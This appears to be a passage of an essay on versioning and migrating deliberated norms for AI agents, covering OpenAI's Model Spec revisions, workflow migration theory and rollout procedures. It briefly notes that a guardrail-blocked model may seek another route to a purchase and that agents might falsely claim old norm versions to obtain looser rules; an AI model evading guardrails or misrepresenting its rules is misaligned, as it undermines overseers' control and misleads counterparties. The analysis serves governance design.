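The table describes a hypothetical company that adopted the Stanford forum's approval norm in April 2026 and changed it after a second round that November. No company has done this, and all of version 2.0 is invented.

| Part of the record | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Ask for approval before finalising an action. | Ask for approval before finalising an action, except a purchase of up to 100 dollars that the user can cancel for free. Always ask before another company's agent makes a booking. |
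| In force from | 1 April 2026 | 1 May 2027 |
| Scope | Household agents in the United States and India | The same |
| Authority level | Users can't switch it off (company's choice) | Users may lower the limit but not raise it (public's choice) |
| Replaces | Nothing | Version 1.0 |
| Public input | Stanford forum, November 2025, 503 people. More open to risky uses with safeguards such as approval. No percentages published | Second round, November 2026, with the vote and the main reasons for each sentence |
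| Capability facts assumed | Time horizon of about five hours. The user sees the product and price before paying | 1% of purchases are wrong, users catch half of the mistakes, and each request costs 50 cents of attention |
| Review trigger | Agents gain a new kind of final action | Either percentage changes by half, or November 2027 arrives |

The text of each published version has to stay fixed. If the company corrects even a comma, it should publish a new version at a new address and leave the old one where it was, because an auditor investigating a payment from last June needs the words that applied then.

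The record should also separate the public's decisions from the company's. The published summaries of the Stanford forum don't cover whether users may switch approval off, so a company that adopted the norm would have to decide that itself. Unless the record labeled that decision as the company's, later readers would attribute it to the public.

The record should describe agents' capabilities as they were when the forum deliberated, not when the norms were adopted. Version 1.0 assumes a time horizon of about five hours, the best measured value when the forum met. By April 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours, so anyone reading the record could see that the norm was already out of date when it was adopted.

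Listing the facts behind a limit, and not just the limit itself, also lets outsiders check the numbers. The $100 limit in version 2.0 comes from the earlier formula, 0.50 / (0.01 × 0.5), which assumes that users catch half of all mistakes. A critic could point out that this may be far too optimistic, because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

### Three classes of change

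Many software projects give each release a number with three parts, such as 2.4.1. The last part goes up for a fix that users can install without noticing a difference, the middle part for a new feature that leaves the old ones working, and the first part for a change that breaks something people relied on. Norms could be numbered the same way. The classes below are a proposal, not an existing practice.

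| Class | What changes | Example | Public mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification (1.0.1) | Only the wording. Every case the old text settled keeps its answer | Adding that clicking "Buy now" finalises a purchase | None, but anyone may challenge the label |
| Extension (1.1) | An uncovered case gets an answer | Asking before another company's agent makes a booking | An interim ruling at once, then a decision at the next round |
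| Reversal (2.0) | A settled case gets a different answer, or the norm loses authority | Dropping approval for small purchases | A full round before the change takes effect |

If one release contains changes of several classes, as version 2.0 does, the highest class determines the version number, but each change should carry its own label. Emergency restrictions after a serious incident would be exempt from the wait.

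The company has an incentive to call a reversal a clarification, so it shouldn't classify its own changes. Organisers could give 200 people the old text and another 200 the new one, ask both groups what an agent must do in the same set of cases, and treat a case as settled if at least 80% of those reading the old text agree. Suppose the company adds that moving money between a user's own accounts isn't final, and calls this a clarification. If 85% of those reading the old text say it requires approval, and only 40% of those reading the new text do, the company has reversed the norm. If readers of the old text are split 55 to 45, the old text hadn't settled the case, and the change is an extension. With groups of this size, a gap of up to about 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

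OpenAI's release notes show why the label matters. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its Model Spec "clarifies" that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For an agent, that output could be a web page or a file that someone else wrote. Readers who thought the earlier text gave such material no authority would call this a reversal.

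### Eight versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec has the best public version history of any norm set discussed so far. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, counts eight versions up to October 2026. The table leaves out a version from spring 2025.

| Version | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May 2024 | First version |
| 12 February 2025 | Longer text, which OpenAI placed in the public domain |
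| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents, a new top authority level, some changes based on public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on mental health, reliance on AI companions and tool outputs |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Outdated guidance for older models removed, a section on capabilities and limits added |
| 29 October 2026 | Whole text reorganised around five values |

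When OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, it invited the public to comment for two weeks and promised to report over the next year on changes and on its response to the feedback (OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*). The second version ran to 63 pages, according to The Decoder. OpenAI moved the source text to GitHub, where anyone can compare two versions line by line, and announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The archive OpenAI keeps on GitHub starts with the second version.

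New versions have appeared every 4.2 months on average, about as often as time horizons double, but a single norm can go unrevised for much longer. OpenAI added its principle on side effects in September 2025, and its release notes list no change to it until October 2026. Time horizons would have grown about tenfold in those thirteen and a half months. Each norm should therefore have its own date and version number. Otherwise, a new date on the document will make old norms look recent.

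The August 2026 revision illustrates why a record should state what each norm assumes about the models' capabilities. OpenAI had explained in March that some of its guidance made up for weaknesses in earlier models. For example, the Spec advised models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation, which newer models learn to do in training. In August, OpenAI removed guidance written for models that predate this kind of reasoning. No values had to change for that guidance to become useless. If the record had included the note "assumes the model doesn't reason before it answers", editors would have known when to delete the guidance.

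The October revision went much further. It replaced the old main headings, such as "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together", with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae, OpenAI presents this mainly as an explanation of values already in the document. But the revision also changed some of the norms. 日本時事新聞 describes a new principle, at the highest authority level, that models should cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or shut them down. The previous version already included an instruction for models not to aim at avoiding shutdown, but it had no separate section on oversight.

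The wording of the principle on side effects became more protective. Models now need explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. But the principle now has a lower authority level, which makes the change a reversal under the proposed classes.

### How OpenAI drafts and tests the text

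OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. In March 2026, OpenAI called this a compromise between describing current models with all their faults and describing an ideal in the distant future. Most updates are prompted by public feedback, problems that staff find during development and testing, changes in the company's other policies, and new capabilities or products.

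A short horizon keeps the text realistic but works poorly for deliberated norms. People's views are already about ten months old when agents act on a norm from a one-off forum. A forum may also choose something that models can't yet do. In that case, the company should publish the norm and mark it as not yet followed, because leaving it out until the models are ready would hide the public's decision.

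When training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the model or the Spec until they match. This is sensible for norms the company wrote itself. It is more worrying for norms the public chose, because the company could change them to fit a misbehaving model when the model is supposed to follow them.

OpenAI judges the Spec by whether people can form accurate expectations from it, whether staff can use it to design tests and make decisions, and whether it can evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target". OpenAI calls the last criterion revisability but hasn't set a numerical limit for it, such as a maximum number of reversals per year, so outsiders can't tell when the Spec fails it.

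*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Spec. The suite is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few representative scenarios for each. Newer models complied better than older ones. OpenAI attributes this mostly to real progress but acknowledges a small effect from testing old models against recent policies. For example, an unchanged model could score 90% in August and 85% in November because the text had changed. Each score should therefore be reported with both the model and the version of the norms.

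The Model Spec covers the basic parts of a version record well. Each version has a fixed text, a date and a scope, each principle has an authority level, and a changelog lists the main differences. However, the Spec has no review triggers with thresholds, and its link to public input is weak.

### A survey of a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the company's attempt to create that link. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They could all read English but could write in their native language, and they didn't read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about what an AI should do, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

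People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% probably refers to pairs of answers, in which case ranking at random would score 50%. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

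OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if the number of participants grows.

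The company sorted proposals into "clarifications", where people wanted what the Spec was already meant to say but its wording was loose, and "change-of-principles", where they wanted something different from what was intended. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. Proposals that affected higher authority levels were less likely to be adopted. Reviewers also considered risks that people couldn't detect by ranking single answers, such as whether a permissive rule would allow targeted political persuasion on a mass scale.

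That is a fair reason for caution, but it also shows the method's limits. Participants had no briefing on such risks and no discussion, so the survey wasn't public deliberation. OpenAI also never showed them the final proposals, and it concedes that it may have misread what they meant. The first draft of the norms can therefore already differ from what the public decided.

OpenAI published the survey on 27 August 2025 and the new version of the Spec 16 days later, on 12 September. That is much faster than the five months Anthropic took for one principle, though a document is easier to change than a model.

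### Tracing the changes to October 2026

A reader could look for these changes in the October 2026 text by using the GitHub archive to list every sentence that changed in September 2025, then searching for each one in the later versions. But it is hard to tell which of those sentences came from the survey, because OpenAI credits it with "several other improvements" in the September release note and doesn't name them. The reader would have to match the changed sentences by hand with the proposals in the August post.

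The same release note also includes clarified language in "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together", two headings that OpenAI has since replaced. The survey doesn't appear in OpenAI's October release note, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. So people can trace much of the wording but can't reliably trace the public's role in it.

Later edits may also have changed the guidance on questions that participants had answered. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. A year earlier, the public had disagreed with the Spec on subjects that included pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The new wording may well be closer to what people wanted, but nothing in the release note indicates that anyone compared it with participants' answers.

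### Anthropic's constitution

The same problem is harder with Anthropic's constitution. The public's one known addition, a principle on people with disabilities, was in the list that Anthropic had used since 2023. Anthropic rewrote the constitution in January 2026, and someone looking for that principle must now judge whether general passages on fair treatment and on protecting vulnerable groups cover it.

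In the January text of its constitution, Anthropic says it expects the document to change in important ways and intends to revise it as its understanding improves. It also asks Claude models for feedback on the document. The constitution takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidance for Claude when they conflict. But it gives the public no role in approving changes and sets no dates for review. It is unclear whether Anthropic has revised the text since January.

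Explanations are harder to compare line by line than a list, but they can show the purpose of a deliberated norm. If the constitution gave the reason for a public principle, such as that people with disabilities often can't use the standard version of a service, a reader could check whether a new passage still serves that purpose. A record could include both a short fixed text for comparison and the public's reasons for it.

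### When a rewrite loses the public's decision

A company can accidentally remove a public decision from the norms while editing them. An editor trying to make a long document readable will merge similar sentences, drop exceptions that look fussy and move details under broader headings. One of those exceptions may be a compromise that half of a forum insisted on, but nobody votes on the rewrite, because it looks like ordinary editing.

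In the October revision, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that style should adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted material included sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which he considers values, not style. As far as anyone knows, the public hadn't voted on these sections, but OpenAI could have removed a norm that people did choose by classifying it as style too.

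Small losses also add up. Suppose each rewrite changes the answer in 3% of the cases the text had settled, too few for readers to notice. After seven rewrites, as many as the Model Spec has had, about 19% of the answers could be different. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last text the public approved, not just with the previous version.

A published text at least makes the loss visible, which is the best reply to this worry. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. The October revision supports this. 日本時事新聞 set the old and new headings side by side within four days, and Mowshowitz published a critique based on a full comparison a day later. If OpenAI had kept its norms only in its training data, neither could have known that anything had changed.

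A public record of changes has limits, though. In the release note that Releasebot copied, OpenAI mentions revised guidance on side effects but not the lower authority level, which appears in the changelog. When a company moves and rewords most of a document at once, a comparison of the two versions marks nearly everything as changed, and the important edits are hard to find. The public text also leaves out some details of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. A reader who notices that a norm has been removed can only complain, unless the company has agreed in advance to restore it.

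The published text would be more useful if every reorganisation came with a table showing where each publicly chosen norm went and whether its wording, scope or authority changed. A permanent set of test cases from each public round would also help. OpenAI has published its survey data, so it could use the Model Spec Ranker to rank the answers to the August 2025 prompts under the October 2026 text. It would have to redo the ranking under the old text with the same underlying model, so that only the text differed. If agreement with the participants fell from 80% to 70%, the rewrite would have moved the Spec away from what they wanted, and OpenAI could find out which prompts caused the drop before it trained a model on the new text.

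## Moving running agents from old norms to new ones

Publishing a new version of a norm doesn't change what running agents do. An agent may store the old norm in several places, and many agents will be halfway through a task when the new version takes effect. Migration has to replace the old norm everywhere without disrupting those tasks.

### Where an agent keeps a norm

Suppose a company's agents had to ask before any purchase above $500, and a new round of deliberation replaced this rule with one to ask before any non-refundable purchase. The old norm could still be in five places. The times in the table are rough estimates.

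| Place | How the company changes it | Time | How the old norm can survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Trains the model further | Weeks to months | The model still tends to treat 500 dollars as the limit |
| System instructions | Edits the text the model receives with each task | Hours | Sessions already under way keep the old text |
| Stored memory | Corrects or deletes notes about each user | Hours to days | A note says there is no need to ask below 500 dollars |
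| Tool permissions | Changes the payment software | Minutes for a setting, longer for new code | Users' own exceptions stay in place |
| Instructions to other agents | Sends a correction | Minutes, if the other agent accepts it | The other agent finishes its part under the old instruction |

Weights are the slowest to change, and a new model usually changes much more than one norm. Developers who build agents on another company's model may not choose when it changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name "chat-latest" always refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed that model four times between 5 May and 6 August 2026. An agent built on "chat-latest" gets new behaviour without its developer doing anything. OpenAI recommends a named model for finished products, but these can change too. In March, the company fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handles images, so an agent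 that reads refund terms from a screenshot might have behaved slightly differently the next day.

An agent's instructions are quick to edit, but a company may have many copies to update. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of its reusable prompts, which let several applications share one stored text. A company that instead pastes its norms into each application has to find and edit every copy when the norms change. Long tasks create another kind of copy, because the software shortens the agent's history when it gets too long, and the shortened version may still mention the old 500-dollar limit.

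Memory is harder to update because a note can mix a norm with a preference. "Doesn't want to be asked below 500 dollars" could be something the user said or something the agent wrote down while following the old norm. Deleting all such notes would lose real preferences, but keeping them would preserve the old limit. Agents should record where each note came from and which version of the norms was in force when they wrote it. Corrections also don't always spread. On Habermolt, for example, they didn't always reach opinions that agents had already submitted.

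Tool permissions are the most reliable place for a rule, because they work whatever the model tends to do. In July 2026, OpenAI added monthly spending caps that, once reached, make further requests fail. These caps limit what a customer pays OpenAI, not what an agent spends in shops, but a payment tool can work the same way. A tool that enforced the old 500-dollar limit only had to check the price, but under the new norm it also has to check whether the shop gives refunds. If users have written rules that let some actions run without a prompt, as many have in Claude Code, the company also has to decide whether those exceptions still apply after the norm changes.

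Even careful updates leave some agents only partly updated. If each of the five places gets the new norm in 95% of agents, and failures are independent, 0.95⁵ or about 77% of agents are fully updated, and the other 23% still have the old norm in at least one place. When a new norm is stricter, the company should change the tools first, because they can block a purchase while the slower places are still being updated.

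*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting norms both in the training data and in guardrails, software that monitors an agent and constrains its actions. Engineers can update the guardrails without fully retraining the agent, but the model will still follow the old norms it learned in training. For example, if it learned to buy 300-dollar non-refundable tickets freely and the new guardrail blocks such a purchase, the model may look for another way to buy the ticket. Repeated blocks of the same kind are a good sign that the company should retrain the model.

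### What to do with a task in progress

Companies had this problem long before AI agents, with workflow systems, which pass office work from one step to the next. *Dynamic Change Within Workflow Systems* (Ellis, Keddara and Rozenberg, 1995) describes an electronics company that ships orders and bills customers at the same time, then decides to bill first and ship afterwards. Each procedure works on its own, but some orders have been shipped and not yet billed when the change happens. If those orders move to the new procedure at the point after shipping, only filing the paperwork remains, and the customers never get a bill.

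A company has four main options for a task in progress.

The company can let a running task finish under the old version of the norms. If it also holds back new work until the old work is done, Ellis and colleagues call this flushing, which is safe but might take years in a large firm. Running both versions side by side avoids the wait. Van der Aalst, in *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug*, points out that with long tasks the versions pile up. A mortgage lasts 20 to 30 years, so a lender that changed its process every month would have hundreds of versions running. Most agents' tasks end within hours or days, so running versions side by side is much easier for them than for a bank. The exceptions are standing jobs such as "keep my insurance up to date", which never finish.

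Letting an agent finish its current task before it adopts a new norm can also be dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a care robot designed to complete its current task before switching to emergency procedures. In a formal model of the design, a verification tool found a case where the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot called for help after the four-minute limit set by its rules. The robot was switching tasks, not norms, but a new norm that prevents serious harm shouldn't wait for old tasks either.

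The company can switch the task at once, which is how the customers in the electronics example ended up without a bill.

A running agent can switch to the new norms at a checkpoint. Van der Aalst compares the old and new processes to find a "change region", the part of the process that the change affects. A task inside the region stays on the old version until it leaves. For a purchase, the region might run from choosing an item to paying for it, so an agent wouldn't change norms while a shop was processing its payment. Standing jobs also need a deadline for switching, in case they never leave the region.

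Finally, the company can undo the work and restart it under the new version. This gives the cleanest result if the agent has only searched and drafted. Undoing the work is expensive if the agent has spent money, and impossible if the agent has sent an email.

### Could it have happened under the new version?

Workflow researchers consider a task safe to move to a new version if everything in its log could also have happened under that version. Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2003), in *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, credit the basic idea to 1998 work by Casati and others. Ellis and colleagues had used a looser criterion, which required the work to finish according to either the old procedure or the new one.

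Rinderle and colleagues changed the test in two ways. First, when a task repeats in cycles, only the latest cycle counts. Otherwise a patient whose treatment began two years ago could never move to a plan that includes a newly developed drug. Similarly, an agent that orders groceries every week can adopt a new norm if this week's order complies. Second, each step must have used the same information that it would have used under the new version.

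Many changes can be checked without replaying the whole log. If the new version inserts a step, it is enough to check that the steps right after it haven't started, or that the new step lies on a branch the task skipped. The researchers demonstrated a prototype by inserting a diabetes test into a medical process with 2,000 patients' treatments under way. The software moved the treatments that passed the check to the new version and left the others on the old one.

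Workflow systems follow steps laid out in advance, whereas an AI agent chooses its own. Norms usually rule out some actions rather than prescribe steps. For agents, the test therefore becomes whether the new version of the norm would have allowed every logged action, given what had happened before it. This adaptation is an analogy, and it works only if the log is complete.

### A ticket bought under the old norm

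Suppose the new norm takes effect while an agent is arranging a trip. Under the old norm, the agent bought a $300 non-refundable flight without asking. It still has to book a $700 refundable hotel and a $40 non-refundable museum ticket.

The task fails the test because the new norm requires approval before the agent buys the flight. It would have passed if the agent had only searched for flights, if the fare had been refundable, or if the user had happened to approve the purchase. The table shows whether the agent asks about each purchase under each remedy.

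| Remedy | Flight (300, non-refundable) | Hotel (700, refundable) | Museum (40, non-refundable) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish under the old norm | Already bought without asking | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Switch at once | Already bought without asking | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Follow both norms until the trip is booked | Already bought without asking | Asks | Asks |
| Undo and restart | Cancels, then asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |

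Switching at once has the worst result. The user ends up with a non-refundable flight and a 700-dollar hotel, 1,000 dollars in all, without having approved either. The old norm would have required approval for the hotel and the new one for the flight, so neither would have allowed both bookings without approval. Switching at a checkpoint after each payment doesn't help, because the agent has already passed one. Waiting for a checkpoint at the end of the trip means finishing under the old norm.

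Following both norms is the best remedy here. The trip as a whole then complies with the old norm, which satisfies Ellis and colleagues' criterion, and every remaining purchase complies with the new one. The agent has to ask one more question than either norm would require for the two bookings. It can't follow both versions if they contradict each other, for instance if one requires an agent to reveal whom it represents and the other forbids this. In that case, the agent should finish under the old version, or stop and ask if finishing would cause serious harm.

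Someone still has to decide what to do about the flight. The agent should at least tell the user about it, because some airlines allow free cancellation for a day. After that, somebody has to bear the loss if the ticket is cancelled. Suppose 1,000 agents have bought such tickets and a tenth of the users would have refused. Cancelling every ticket would cost 300,000 dollars and upset the 900 people who wanted to travel. Keeping the tickets and refunding the 100 who object would cost 30,000 dollars. The refunds would actually come to more than that, since some people whose plans had changed for other reasons would also ask for their money back.

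### Repeal and annulment

Whether the company owes those refunds depends on how it removed the old norm. Lawyers distinguish repeal, which ends a norm from some date but generally leaves its past effects in place, from annulment, which treats the norm as if it had never been in force and so cancels its past effects as well. *Changing legal systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) models both in defeasible logic, where a conclusion holds only until another rule defeats it.

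Retroactive changes are awkward to model because they involve two timelines. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, describes one timeline inside each version of the law and another for how the law changes from version to version. Suppose the agent bought the flight on 28 April and the company changed the norm on 1 May. If the company repealed the old norm, the purchase counts as allowed no matter when someone checks. If it annulled the norm, the purchase counted as allowed on 29 April but no longer does on 2 May. To capture this difference, the company has to record when it made each change as well as which norm applied on 28 April.

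The usual methods for revising a set of beliefs remove a belief and keep the rest consistent. Rotolo had earlier argued that these methods don't suit retroactive changes, but in this paper he partly changes his mind and finds that, under some restrictions, they can capture important aspects of repeal and annulment. They can also capture aspects of derogation, which leaves a norm in force but makes an exception to it. *Logics for Legal Dynamics* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2015) later models all three in a logic that represents time directly. These are theories of law, so applying them to agents is again an analogy.

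For agents, repeal should be the default, because the agent followed the norm in force at the time and the user, the airline and the company all relied on it. On this view, the company owes no refund for the flight, though it may choose to give one. Annulment makes sense if the old norm was never valid. For example, a company might drop an approval requirement, call the change a clarification and skip the public round. Its users would lose a protection the public had chosen for them, so the company should compensate those who lost money as a result.

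Annulment also suits effects that continue and are easy to end. If an old norm let agents save card details with shops and a new one forbids it, repeal would stop agents from saving more cards but leave thousands already on file. Annulment would delete those too, which takes little effort and protects everyone. A company can combine repeal and annulment by letting completed purchases stand while ending saved cards, shared folders and any other access that the new norm doesn't allow. For effects that can't be reversed, such as a message someone has already read, annulment can only mean a correction or compensation.

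Auditors should still judge each past action by the version in force when the agent took it. If they used the norms as they stand after the annulment, they could wrongly count a thousand agents that had followed their instructions as violators, and real violations would be harder to find.

### Norms that change from one sentence to the next

Some changes to norms come much faster than rounds of public deliberation. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) studies an agent that takes new norms from people in conversation. In the paper's example, a woman called Karli tells the agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions.

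Their system stores each statement as a norm with a time stamp, the situation it applies to, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden. Whenever the agent is about to carry out a plan, it works out whether the person currently permits it. For sensitive matters, anything without a permission counts as forbidden. Conflicts between statements are settled as follows:

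- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition if the permission falls entirely within it, as with the prescriptions.
- A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission covered.
- If a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two only partly overlap, the prohibition wins wherever both apply, whichever came first.

The last rule can keep an old ban in force after a new permission is added. Suppose an agent is banned from making purchases above 500 dollars without asking, and the company adds "you may make refundable purchases without asking". The two norms overlap in cases like the 700-dollar hotel, but neither contains the other, so the old ban applies and the agent still asks about the hotel. To exempt refundable purchases, the company would have to permit "refundable purchases above 500 dollars", which the ban fully covers.

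This happens to make agents follow both norms, which is what a task in progress needs. If the arrangement is permanent, though, old restrictions pile up unless somebody words each new permission exactly right. Olson and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system doesn't have to delete norms, but each new version of a deliberated norm set should state which old norms it withdraws.

The researchers tested the approach with SocialBot, an agent on Microsoft Teams that answers questions about what people like. They generated 1,536 short dialogues covering every type of conflict. In each, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user then asks about the preferences. In one dialogue, Plato says not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says the agent may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is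 "I can't say". SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and compared the score only with random guessing among five responses. The experiment shows that the program applies their rules properly to simple sentences, but not that the rules match what people mean. For example, Plato may well have intended to let Socrates know about the juice.

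Olson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested a single kind of action on synthetic data. The agent must already know that juice is a drink, and it can't weigh the norms of several people against each other. A company could treat a deliberated norm set as the statements of one person, but the agent would still have to reconcile it with what its user says. Obligations in this system permit actions but never prompt them, so "ask before buying" has to be written as a ban on buying without asking.

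Calinescu and colleagues study sets of rules written by several stakeholders. One rule for a care robot required it to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another blocked calls for four minutes if a user had fallen and refused help. Each rule seems reasonable, but they conflict if the alarm goes off soon after the fall. A checking tool found this conflict. A second tool, which checks the whole set together, found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person can't agree to the call. The revised rule blocks calls for only one minute, and only if the person is responsive.

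A new norm can cause the same trouble with norms that haven't changed. Changing one rule in a set of 50 means checking it against the other 49, then checking the whole set for problems that involve three or more rules. Calinescu and colleagues can do this before deployment, but they list as an open challenge how to keep the guarantees these checks provide while an agent adapts to new norms at run time.

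### When agents on different versions meet

During a migration, some agents have the new norm and others don't. If a share *p* of agents has switched and they meet at random, the chance that two agents have different versions is

2p(1 − p)

If two agents are picked at random, the chance that they have different norms is 50% when half of all agents have switched and still 18% when 90% have. A mismatch is more likely when more agents work together. If five agents handle parts of a trip and 90% of all agents have switched, the chance that all five have the new norm is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. When the agents belong to different companies, nobody can set a single date for all of them to switch.

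The most likely failure happens when an agent delegates to another agent that still has the old norm. For example, a travel agent with the new norm asks a hotel-booking agent to find a room. The booking agent, still following the old norm, treats anything below 500 dollars as approved and pays for a non-refundable room. To prevent this, the travel agent should pass on the restriction itself ("get approval before any non-refundable payment") along with the version number. The booking agent can then follow the restriction even if it has never received the new version.

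When two agents following different versions of the norms act together, a sensible default is to apply the restrictions of both versions. This can lead to deadlock, which Van der Aalst lists among the errors that careless switching causes in workflows. For example, if a buyer's agent must not pay a deposit until the seller confirms the booking, and the seller's agent, under a newer version, must not confirm until it receives the deposit, both will wait forever. Agents therefore need a time limit, after which they hand the matter to a person.

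Some agents will also take advantage of the mixture of old and new versions. A shop that sells non-refundable tickets would prefer buyers' agents that don't have to ask before buying, and if agents announced their versions openly, it could offer its best prices only to those. An agent should therefore reveal only the restrictions that affect the deal. An agent could also falsely claim to have an old version to be held to looser rules, so a claim about a version should count only if the other side can verify it, perhaps through a certificate.

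### A procedure for migration

A company could migrate its agents in five steps.

1. List every place where the old norm is stored and every task in progress, including work that agents have delegated to others.
2. Test the new norm together with the unchanged ones, and check the log of each task in progress. Move the tasks that pass, and let the others follow both norms until they finish.
3. Switch a small random group of agents first, then larger groups.
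4. Check what the agents actually do.
5. Keep a way back.

The available evidence on the first step is mostly about tools. According to its release notes, OpenAI in 2026 gave developers control over when agents create memories and where they store them, and gave administrators control over hosted tools. The notes show that a company can find and change more of an agent than before, but they don't show how many old norms an inventory would miss.

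The second step has the best support, at least for ordinary workflows, where Rinderle and colleagues proved that their quick checks are correct. Tests of the agent's behaviour need many cases to detect a small change. Suppose agents followed an unchanged norm in 99% of test cases before an update and 97% afterwards. With 200 cases each time, chance could explain a difference of up to 2.7 percentage points, so the company couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. With 2,000 cases each time, the limit is about 0.9 points, so the drop is clear. An update can also change default settings. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it set the default reasoning level to "medium". Developers should keep such settings the same when they compare two models, or they won't know what caused a difference.

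Switching agents in stages, a common practice in software, exposes fewer tasks to a faulty version at first, but a small first stage can miss rare errors. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and the new version causes a serious error in one task out of 10,000. If 1% of agents have switched, they carry out 1,000 tasks a day, and there is only about a 10% chance that the error will appear that day. If 10% have switched, the chance is 63%. A small first stage also provides little evidence about how updated agents deal with each other. With 1% switched, only one random pair in 10,000 consists of two updated agents, so the company should test such pairs separately in a simulated market.

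For the fourth step, two purchases can show which norm an agent follows. Under the old norm, an agent asks before booking a 510-dollar refundable hotel but not a 490-dollar non-refundable one, and under the new norm it does the opposite. An agent that asks before booking either one is following both norms, perhaps because someone forgot to withdraw the old one. The company should repeat the test everywhere the old norm might remain: in a new session, late in a long one, with a real user's memory loaded, and through another agent. Calinescu and colleagues show that engineers can formally verify a model of a robot against its rules, but there is no comparable model of a language model, so for most agents this step depends on tests like OpenAI's Model Spec Evals.

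Rolling back a norm is also a migration, and it can be unsafe even when the original change was safe. In van der Aalst's shipping example, every order can move safely from a process that sends the goods and then the bill to one that does both in parallel. But an order that has been billed but not yet shipped can't move back, because it has no matching place in the old process. Likewise, if a new norm only removes restrictions, every task in progress passes the test going forward, but some will fail going back. The new norm in the travel example removes one restriction and adds another, so tasks can fail in both directions. An agent that has paid for the 700-dollar hotel room without asking would be in breach as soon as the company restored the old norm.

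The old version may also no longer be available. OpenAI removed two older image models from its service in May 2026, and an agent that depended on either of them could not have gone back to it. A company should therefore be able to run the old model until the last tasks begun under the new version have finished. It should also not use a rollback to drop a restriction that the public has just chosen. If the new norm causes trouble, the company can have its agents follow both norms again while it looks for the fault. This switch takes a few hours, and users will have to answer a few unnecessary questions in the meantime.

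## Moving users and organisations to the new norms

Even if every agent switches to a new norm overnight, their users will still expect the old one. In the earlier example, agents used to ask before any purchase above 500 dollars, and now they ask before any non-refundable purchase, whatever the price. A firm may have relied on the old norm for a year without reading it.

### What people have built on the old norm

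Suppose a small firm's agent makes 100 purchases a month. Ten cost more than 500 dollars, and six of those are refundable. Twenty of the other 90 are non-refundable. The agent asked ten times a month under the old norm and asks 24 times under the new one, but it no longer asks about the six refundable purchases over 500 dollars, and the firm relied on those prompts.

The lost prompts are more dangerous than the extra ones, because nothing alerts users to them. Someone who relied on prompts to catch large purchases won't get one when the agent buys a refundable machine for 3,000 dollars, and may discover the purchase only after the refund period has ended. The extra prompts are visible, but they can halt an automated process. If the agent orders supplies at night and one 40-dollar item can't be returned, the order now waits until someone can approve it in the morning.

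Organisations also base their own rules on how an agent behaves. A finance department that requires a person to check every large payment may count the agent's request for approval as that check. If the agent stops asking, the firm breaks its own rule without anyone having decided to. Users have granted permissions, such as access to a company card, assuming the agent would ask before spending a lot. Some people also become attached to the way a particular AI behaves, though the evidence for this comes from chatbots and companion apps.

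### Better updates, worse results

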